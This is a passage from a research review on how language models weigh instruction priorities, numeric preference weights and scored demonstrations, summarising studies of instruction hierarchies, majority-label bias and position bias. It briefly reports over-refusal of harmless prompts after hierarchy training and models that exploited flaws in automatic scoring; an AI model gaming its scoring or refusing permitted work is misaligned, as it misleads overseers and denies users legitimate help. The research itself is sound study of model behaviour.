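Fine-tuning can teach a model more priority levels. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Bolliger and Jäger (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to recognise five levels. Numbered 0 to 4, they are the platform's policy, the developer's system prompt, the user's saved settings, the user's message and tool output. Special markers show where each level starts and ends, and an added set of parameters encodes each token's level.

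The main training stage uses about 8,700 prompts. Most of them contain a conflict and come with two replies, one that obeys the higher level and one that obeys the lower. Training makes the first reply more probable relative to the second. It aims for a larger difference when the violation is more serious. For a conflict between a higher level i and a lower level j, the required margin is

0.3 × (j − i) × (4 − i).

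The margin is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8 when tool output contradicts the platform's policy, but only 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3 when it contradicts the user's message.

The model obeyed the higher level in 24.5 percent of test conflicts before training and 83.8 percent afterwards. Much of this gain came from learning the markers, which were new to the model. The untrained model gave an empty answer to about half of the prompts that contained them. With the same conflicts rewritten as plain text, the untrained model obeyed the higher level in 66.0 percent of cases and the trained model in 79.3 percent.

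The trained model obeyed the higher level in 72 percent of conflicts between neighbouring levels and in 97.5 percent of conflicts between the platform's policy and tool output. Under a pure priority rule, the distance between two levels would make no difference. The required margins reward distance, but the untrained model showed the same pattern, so part of the effect may come from the text itself, since a platform policy looks very different from a tool's output.

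A version trained with only three levels supports this explanation. Its training merged the top three levels into one, so it never learned to rank them. It still did fairly well on two of the three possible conflicts between them, but obeyed the developer over the user's saved settings only 51 percent of the time. Bolliger and Jäger suggest that it recognised the typical wording of platform policies.

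Training on a hierarchy can also make a model refuse harmless requests. With the margins above, the model refused 5.7 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with 12.0 percent when every violation had the same margin. A similar version without the added parameters for each token's level refused 57.6 percent. Each result comes from a single training run.

Such training can transfer to new conflicts. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trained two models on prompts in which the system message and the user's message ask for different operations on the same text. Both then followed the hierarchy better on four benchmarks whose conflicts weren't in the training data. But this training ties priority to fixed roles, while ManyIH-Bench requires a model to apply an order that changes from prompt to prompt.

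### Trading constraints by degree

Weights are harder to use than priorities because the model has to balance several constraints rather than just find the most important one. Goel and colleagues tested both on 355 planning problems written in ordinary language. A Gemini model either answered directly or wrote code for an optimisation program, which then found the answer. In their own method, also called ASTOR, the model states the requirements and preferences in a formal language, and a program uses them to find the answer.

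| Problems | Direct answer | Optimisation code | ASTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 340 problems with priorities | 55.0% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| The 75 of these with the most varied priorities | 5.3% | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| The 15 problems with weights | 0% | 60% | 53% |

Models often wrote the priorities down correctly but couldn't find the best plan themselves. On the 75 varied problems, ASTOR made six errors. In five, the model combined preferences and cost in a weighted sum and gave up preferences to save money, even though the preferences had priority. In the sixth, it gave the highest rank to the wishes that the request said to give up first.

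The weighted problems ask for nurses' work schedules. The researchers replaced the weights of 1, 2, 3 and 100 with phrases such as "slightly prefers" and "strongly prefers", so the model had to choose its own numbers. They then scored its schedules with the original weights. The schedules from the optimisation code were always within 2 penalty points of the best possible one. The low accuracy therefore reflects small errors, and even someone who understood the phrases perfectly might have chosen slightly different weights.

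Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, state the weights as numbers. Their models diagnose patients or defer the decision, and the prompt gives the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. Suppose these penalties are 9, 1 and 0.5, and p is the probability of illness. Diagnosing illness has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and diagnosing health has an expected penalty of 9p. The model should defer when both exceed 0.5, which happens when p is between about 6 and 50 percent. If the penalty for a missed illness were only 1, deferring would never be better than diagnosing and would only tie with it at 50 percent.

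The researchers asked each model for its estimate of p and, separately, for its decision. From many such pairs, they inferred which costs would best explain the model's decisions and compared these with the costs in the prompt. GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout all had difficulty adopting the stated costs.

Percentages in a prompt also give uneven control over writing style. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shifted the weight from helpfulness to humour in steps of 0.2, from all helpfulness to all humour. A model that uses the weights well should give somewhat funnier and somewhat less helpful replies at each step. With prompting alone, the results were poorly spread across this range. Models trained for the purpose moved through it smoothly, but their replies were generally worse, and some exploited flaws in the automatic scoring.

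Luo and colleagues' method applies the weights outside the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. It runs the model with each preference separately, raises each word's probability to the power of that preference's weight, and multiplies the results. If a word has a probability of 0.1 with the helpfulness prompt and 0.4 with the humour prompt, equal weights of 0.5 give √0.1 × √0.4 = 0.2 before rescaling. The full method also adjusts the weights as the model writes, to favour whichever preference the reply reflects least. The method gave a better spread than prompting alone.

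Other studies are consistent with this. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that specifying a 1-to-10 scale in the prompt only slightly improved control over properties such as formality, and that models still changed properties they should have left alone. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 models that judged responses often agreed on each response's qualities but preferred different responses because they weighted those qualities differently. Recombining their judgments with new weights could bring the verdicts closer to a chosen standard. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) instead trains a single model with gradient updates to follow percentages at the start of its prompt, so users can change the balance by changing the percentages.

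### Solved conflicts as demonstrations

Neither ManyIH-Bench nor Laddha and colleagues' experiment includes examples of resolved conflicts in the prompt. The closest study of demonstrations, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), has a model work out a rule from demonstrations that contradict each other. Those demonstrations don't show how to resolve a conflict between instructions.

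A direct test could remove the explanatory sentence from ManyIH-Bench and add solved tasks with numbered instructions. The solutions would have to show whether high or low numbers win, and whether the numbers are priorities or weights to be added up. A solved conflict between an instruction tagged 82 and one tagged 40 can show only the direction, because the higher number wins either way. With a third instruction, tagged 61, that agrees with the one tagged 40, the solution would follow the instruction tagged 82 if the tags are priorities, but the other two if they are weights, because 61 and 40 add up to 101.

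## Does repeating an annotated pattern fix the weighting rule?

Repeating a pattern teaches a model to continue it, but several weighting rules can fit the same pattern equally well. If the answer follows the higher-scored of two documents in fifty demonstrations, the demonstrations still don't show how to weight three documents, and fifty more of the same kind wouldn't either. Repetition also strengthens accidental regularities, such as the higher-scored document always coming first.

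### One pattern, several rules

In each row of the table below, one source gives an answer and the rest give the opposite. The other columns show which answer wins under each of four weighting rules.

| Scores | Follow the highest score | Add the scores | Add the scores minus 0.5 | Add the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.6 | Single 0.9 | Single 0.9 | Single 0.9 | Single 0.9 |
| 0.9 against two at 0.6 | Single 0.9 | Pair (0.9 against 1.2) | Single 0.9 (0.4 against 0.2) | Single 0.9 (odds of 9 against 2.25) |
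| 0.9 against three at 0.7 | Single 0.9 | Trio (0.9 against 2.1) | Trio (0.4 against 0.6) | Trio (odds of 9 against 12.7) |
| 0.99 against two at 0.8 | Single 0.99 | Pair (0.99 against 1.6) | Pair (0.49 against 0.6) | Single 0.99 (odds of 99 against 16) |

Demonstrations with only two sources can show that scores matter and that higher is better, but all four rules fit them, however many are given. Varying the number of sources and their scores can narrow the choice. If one source at 0.9 beats two at 0.6, that rules out adding the scores. If three sources at 0.7 beat one at 0.9, that rules out following the highest score. If one source at 0.99 beats two at 0.8, that rules out adding the scores after subtracting 0.5 from each. Only one of the four rules fits all three of these demonstrations.

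The Bayesian account of in-context learning gives the same result. Suppose a model starts with odds of 3 to 1 for "follow the highest score" over "add the log-odds", and assigns a 90% probability to each demonstration obeying the true rule. With only two sources, both rules predict the same winner, so a hundred such demonstrations leave the odds at 3 to 1. A single demonstration in which three sources at 0.7 beat one at 0.9 divides the odds by 9, which makes "add the log-odds" three times as likely as the other rule.

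Even varied demonstrations don't determine the exact weights if they show only which answer wins. If one source scored 0.9 beats two scored 0.6, this shows only that g(0.9) is more than twice g(0.6), where g is the weighting rule, and many curves satisfy that. A demonstration that gives the single source's answer a probability of 80 percent is more informative. If the weights are in log-odds, then g(0.9) − 2g(0.6) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

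Demonstrations from real cases are noisier because the better-supported answer is sometimes wrong. With independent sources and no prior preference between the answers, three sources at 0.7 are right only 59 percent of the time when they contradict one at 0.9. If a developer used the true answers, the demonstrations would favor the single source in about four of every ten such cases. Showing the answer that the rule gives, even when that answer is wrong, would be clearer.

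### What copies add

*From Compression to Expansion* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared adding new demonstrations with repeating old ones on simple tasks, such as replacing a letter with the next one in the alphabet. New demonstrations raised accuracy, while copies left it largely unchanged.

Their simplified mathematical model suggests why. In a single layer of linear attention, the output is an average of contributions from the K demonstrations and the question. If the demonstrations are independent, the random variation in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/(K + 1). Copies aren't independent, so if a prompt contains four demonstrations five times each, their average is as noisy as it would be with one copy of each, but the question's share of the output falls from 1/5 to 1/21. In this model, copying makes the network rely more on the demonstrations without making them more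 informative.

Repeating an example can help with simpler kinds of learning. *VL-ICL Bench* (2024) duplicated examples for a model that reads both images and text. This helped the model learn the name of a type of object from a single example, but it didn't help consistently on other tasks. The paper suggests that inferring an unknown arithmetic operation requires varied examples. Learning a weighting rule is more like inferring an operation than learning a name.

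Repetition can also make a model very confident. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt for LLaMA-7B. The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating a pair of tokens in otherwise random text also made the second token more probable after the first. Its probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 when the two were adjacent and to 0.2 when other tokens separated them.

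Fifty demonstrations could teach a model to reliably favour a document labelled 0.9 without giving it any basis for comparing 0.8 with 0.7.

### Falling back on a default

When the demonstrations fit several rules, the model's answer depends on which rule it tends to apply. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, designed tasks in which only one demonstration shows which rule is correct. In one task, the demonstrations turn "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh", so the rule could be to double the letters or to add two. The deciding demonstration turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", which shows that the rule is to add two.

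The researchers fine-tuned models on these tasks until the models could use the deciding example, then removed it from the prompt. Gemma-2-2B preferred doubling to adding, with 65.5 percent accuracy when doubling was the correct rule and 34.5 percent when adding was. In another task, the model had to pick either the letter in a fixed position or the letter that differed from the others. The demonstrations supported both rules equally, but the model almost always chose by position, so its accuracy was 98 percent when position was the correct rule and 0.5 percent when it wasn't.

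A model that learns from annotated demonstrations probably has a default weighting rule too. To reveal it, a test needs a case where the plausible rules disagree, such as one document scored 0.9 against three scored 0.7. Testing the model on more pairs of documents can't reveal the default, because all the plausible rules agree on pairs.

Examples that distinguish between two rules don't always overcome a model's default. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave GPT-3 models 16 demonstrations that fit two rules. For example, every film review was positive and labeled 1, and every restaurant review was negative and labeled 0. The label could represent either sentiment or topic, and a model's label for a positive restaurant review shows which one it uses. The models were strongly biased toward sentiment.

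The researchers then replaced half of the demonstrations with ones that fit only the intended rule. When this was the less usual rule, such as sorting by topic or length, text-davinci-002 had followed it in 30.5 percent of test cases with ambiguous demonstrations. With eight of the new demonstrations, that rose to 51.6 percent, so the model still did not follow the rule about half the time, even though the prompt now contained enough information to identify it. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may respond better to such demonstrations.

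### Accidental cues

Demonstrations can also fit rules that don't involve the scores. If the higher-scored document is always first, longer and from a particular newspaper, a model could learn to follow any of these cues instead of the scores.

Si and colleagues had models judge whether a second statement follows from the first. The labels fit the second statement's length and its meaning equally well. When length and meaning later disagreed, the original GPT-3 followed length 52 percent of the time, and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 did so 27 percent of the time.

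Even an irrelevant phrase can become a cue for a particular answer. Yan and colleagues added a sentence such as "Looking forward to your choice" to multiple-choice demonstrations whenever the answer was D, then added it to the test questions. With one demonstration, the models' accuracy on questions whose answer was D was 63.6 percent with the phrase and 59.7 percent without it. With five demonstrations, the difference was only 2 points.

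Repeating the answer itself had a larger effect. When D was the correct answer in all five demonstrations, accuracy rose from 59.5 to 77.2 percent on questions whose answer was D and fell from 64.4 to 58.1 percent on the others. Researchers call this preference for the most common answer in the demonstrations majority-label bias.

Liu's models rarely output the correct answer, "dog", after eight demonstrations labelled "cat". Liu then examined Llama-3.2-1B to find where the correct answer was lost. In the middle layers, the representation still favoured "dog" almost 100 percent of the time, but the later layers replaced it with "cat". A repeated label can therefore override an answer that the network has already computed. In Pythia-1B, the problem persisted with 16 demonstrations.

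A prompt in which the answer always comes from "Document A" could have the same effect. The model might identify the higher-scored document correctly and still answer with Document A.

### The order of the demonstrations

Early studies found that the order of the examples mattered a great deal. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues showed in 2021 that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. In 2022, Lu and colleagues found that, depending on the order, a model could perform anywhere from close to guessing to close to the best published results. Si and colleagues credit the 2021 study with identifying recency bias (a tendency to favour answers near the end of the prompt) and majority-label bias.

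The effect seems smaller in newer models. *Order Matters* tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano, using ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. If accuracy is roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would typically differ by about 6 points. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 2.0 points. No order was best everywhere, and the best order for one mathematics dataset gave only average results on another.

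An average can hide the influence of individual demonstrations. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that reordering twelve demonstrations left the average result unchanged, although some attention heads gave the last demonstration 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal. Other heads counteracted this bias, but a demonstration that matched the question still had more influence near the end of the prompt. Fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations didn't strengthen the counteracting heads.

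Jiang and colleagues also found that errors in later demonstrations disrupted a model's internal representation of the task more than errors in earlier ones. *SMMILE* (2025) reports recency bias in models that answer questions about medical images, based on 69 problems where at least one demonstration had the same answer as the question.

The placement of a deciding demonstration could therefore matter for annotated scores. If the only three-document case comes first and many two-document cases follow it, the model may give the deciding case too little weight.

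### Source names that compete with scores

A source's name or description can influence a model regardless of its annotated score. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched the web for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. (This is a different group from the one that put rewards in prompts.) The researchers compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results. Every model favoured some websites and avoided others. All 12 preferred Walmart, and half avoided Expedia.

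These preferences often outweighed the quality of the items. The researchers paired items that met the same requirements, except for one that only the better item met, and looked at cases where the model chose just one of them. In the median case, models chose the worse item 68 percent of the time when it came from a preferred website and the better item came from an avoided one. They chose it 2 percent of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19 percent when both websites were neutral.

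The website names contributed to this preference. Models chose the same item more often when the researchers relabelled it with the name of a preferred website. The preference weakened when the researchers hid the names, supplied missing information about the items, or added a prompt that countered preconceptions about the websites.

General descriptions such as "expert" can have a similar effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models how a group of friends, experts or other language models had answered a yes/no question. Each group was unanimous, and its answer was randomly right half the time, whatever its description. On reading questions, the models adopted a wrong answer 36.5 percent of the time when it came from nine experts, and 16.0 percent when it came from nine other language models. The models' trust in experts wasn't unreasonable, since they hadn't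 been told that the experts did no better than chance.

The researchers measured how far the wrong answers moved the log-odds of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The shift was 7.97 for nine experts, 3.70 for nine language models and 2.31 for nine friends. If the model treated the nine members of each group as independent, these shifts correspond to reliabilities of about 0.71 per expert, 0.60 per language model and 0.56 per friend. The word "expert" worked like an annotated score that the model had learned in training, so a prompt that labels an expert "reliability: 0.6" gives the model two conflicting signals about how much to trust that person.

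Neither study attached reliability scores to its sources, so they don't show whether a score would override the effect of a name. Demonstrations could make the conflict between names and scores worse if the sources the model already prefers also have the highest scores.

### Scores outside the demonstrated range

Demonstrations that use only scores from 0.6 to 0.9 don't show how the rule continues beyond that range. Within it, a model could approximate the log-odds rule with a straight line. The line that gives the correct weights at 0.6 and 0.9 is also nearly right in between. At 0.75, it gives 1.30, and the correct weight is 1.10. At 0.99, however, it gives 2.73 instead of 4.60. A model using this line would give two sources at 0.9 more combined weight (4.39) than a single source at 0.99, whereas the log-odds rule gives the single source slightly more.

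Low scores are a different problem, because demonstrations that use only scores above 0.5 don't show that a weight can be negative. The model might give a source scored 0.2 a positive weight, as Guo and colleagues' small models did with a source that was never right.

None of the studies discussed here tests a learned weighting rule on scores outside its demonstrated range. The closest evidence comes from de Wynter's experiments with artificial tasks, where models did worse when test cases differed from the demonstrations. A developer could avoid relying on extrapolation by including demonstrations at both ends of the scale.

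### A reversed scale

Repetition is more useful for teaching a reversed scale, because every demonstration in which the answer follows the lower-scored source is evidence about the scale's direction. An ideal reasoner would need only a few. Language models may need more, since many of them did not readily adopt flipped labels. None of the studies discussed here tested this with scores that weight sources.

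As with priority numbers, pairs can't show whether the size of the numbers matters or only their order, even if the model has learned the direction. The model also needs cases such as one source labelled 1 against several labelled 2.

### Long prompts

Covering all these cases with hundreds of demonstrations works only if the earlier ones keep their influence. Gupta and colleagues' coin-flip experiments suggest that small models slightly discount older evidence. If each new demonstration reduced the influence of earlier ones by 5 percent, a deciding demonstration would keep only about 8 percent of its influence after fifty uninformative ones.

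It isn't clear that models treat demonstrations this way. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that the order of twelve demonstrations had no effect on average, and none of the studies discussed here measures how much the first of several hundred still influences the answer. An experimenter could test this by moving the deciding demonstration from the beginning to the end of a long prompt and measuring how the probability of each answer changes.

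*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested the same demonstrations in five random orders. On classification tasks, order had little effect when there were many demonstrations, which agrees with earlier studies. On reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations included written steps, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of demonstrations grew. Demonstrations that work through how to weight sources would resemble those in the reasoning tasks, so adding more of them might make accuracy depend more on their order.

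### Balancing the demonstrations

Yan and colleagues recommend balancing the answers in the demonstrations, and the same approach works for accidental cues. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from relying on which document is first, which is longer and which comes from a well-known source. Eight demonstrations can cover every combination of these cues, but four are enough to balance each cue separately. In one demonstration, all three cues point to the winning document. In each of the other three, only one cue points to the winner, and it is a different cue each time. Across the four demonstrations, the score always points to the winner, while each cue does so only half the time.

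Balanced data also helps during fine-tuning. Song and colleagues found that models learned to prefer a website when the training data paired it more often with the better item. Balancing the data reduced an existing preference.

Balanced demonstrations must also be correct. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on networks where numbers on the links show how much one person or account trusts another. The models were highly sensitive to the quality of the demonstrations, and deliberately misleading ones lowered their performance.

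However, balance doesn't identify the weighting rule. A perfectly balanced set of two-document demonstrations still fits all four rules in the table above.

### Stating the rule

Stating the rule in words can remove this ambiguity. An instruction to add log(p/(1 − p)) for each source also covers scores outside the range shown in the examples, and the prompt writer can explain in a sentence that a scale is reversed.

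Stating the rule doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In Si and colleagues' experiments, an instruction made text-davinci-002 follow the less usual rule 24.2 percentage points more often, but made the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, follow it 2.4 points less often. Adding an explanation to each demonstration worked better, raising text-davinci-002's use of the less usual rule by 33.8 points, to 64.3 percent. One explanation was that the review ended with an exclamation mark, so the answer was 1. For annotated scores, the equivalent would be to write out each source's weight and the total in every demonstration.

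### Written reasoning and larger models

Written reasoning and larger models mainly reduce the effects of position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from option A to B, C and D. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points. Reasoning mode was off for all results, but in the last two columns the models wrote out reasoning steps before answering.

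| Model | Direct answer, no demonstrations | Direct answer, five demonstrations | Written reasoning, no demonstrations | Written reasoning, five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The smallest model was by far the most sensitive to position when it answered directly. Demonstrations made Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-V3.2 much more sensitive to position, possibly because the correct options in the demonstrations weren't evenly distributed. Written reasoning usually reduced the effect, though GPT-5.2 had its largest difference when it combined reasoning with demonstrations. In another test, the researchers changed the position of the one useful document among twenty. In English, accuracy varied by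 6.8 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points in GPT-5.2.

These tests concern the position of answers and documents, so they don't show that larger models are equally insensitive to the order of demonstrations. Yan and colleagues found that repetition affected larger models more, especially when the repeated tokens were far apart. Song and colleagues found stronger website preferences in newer models within the Qwen and Llama families.

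Reasoning may help a model notice that its demonstrations fit several rules, and a capable model might choose well among them. For example, it could recognise the scores as probabilities and add the log-odds. But if the developer wanted it to follow the highest score, the same two-document demonstrations would fit that rule too.
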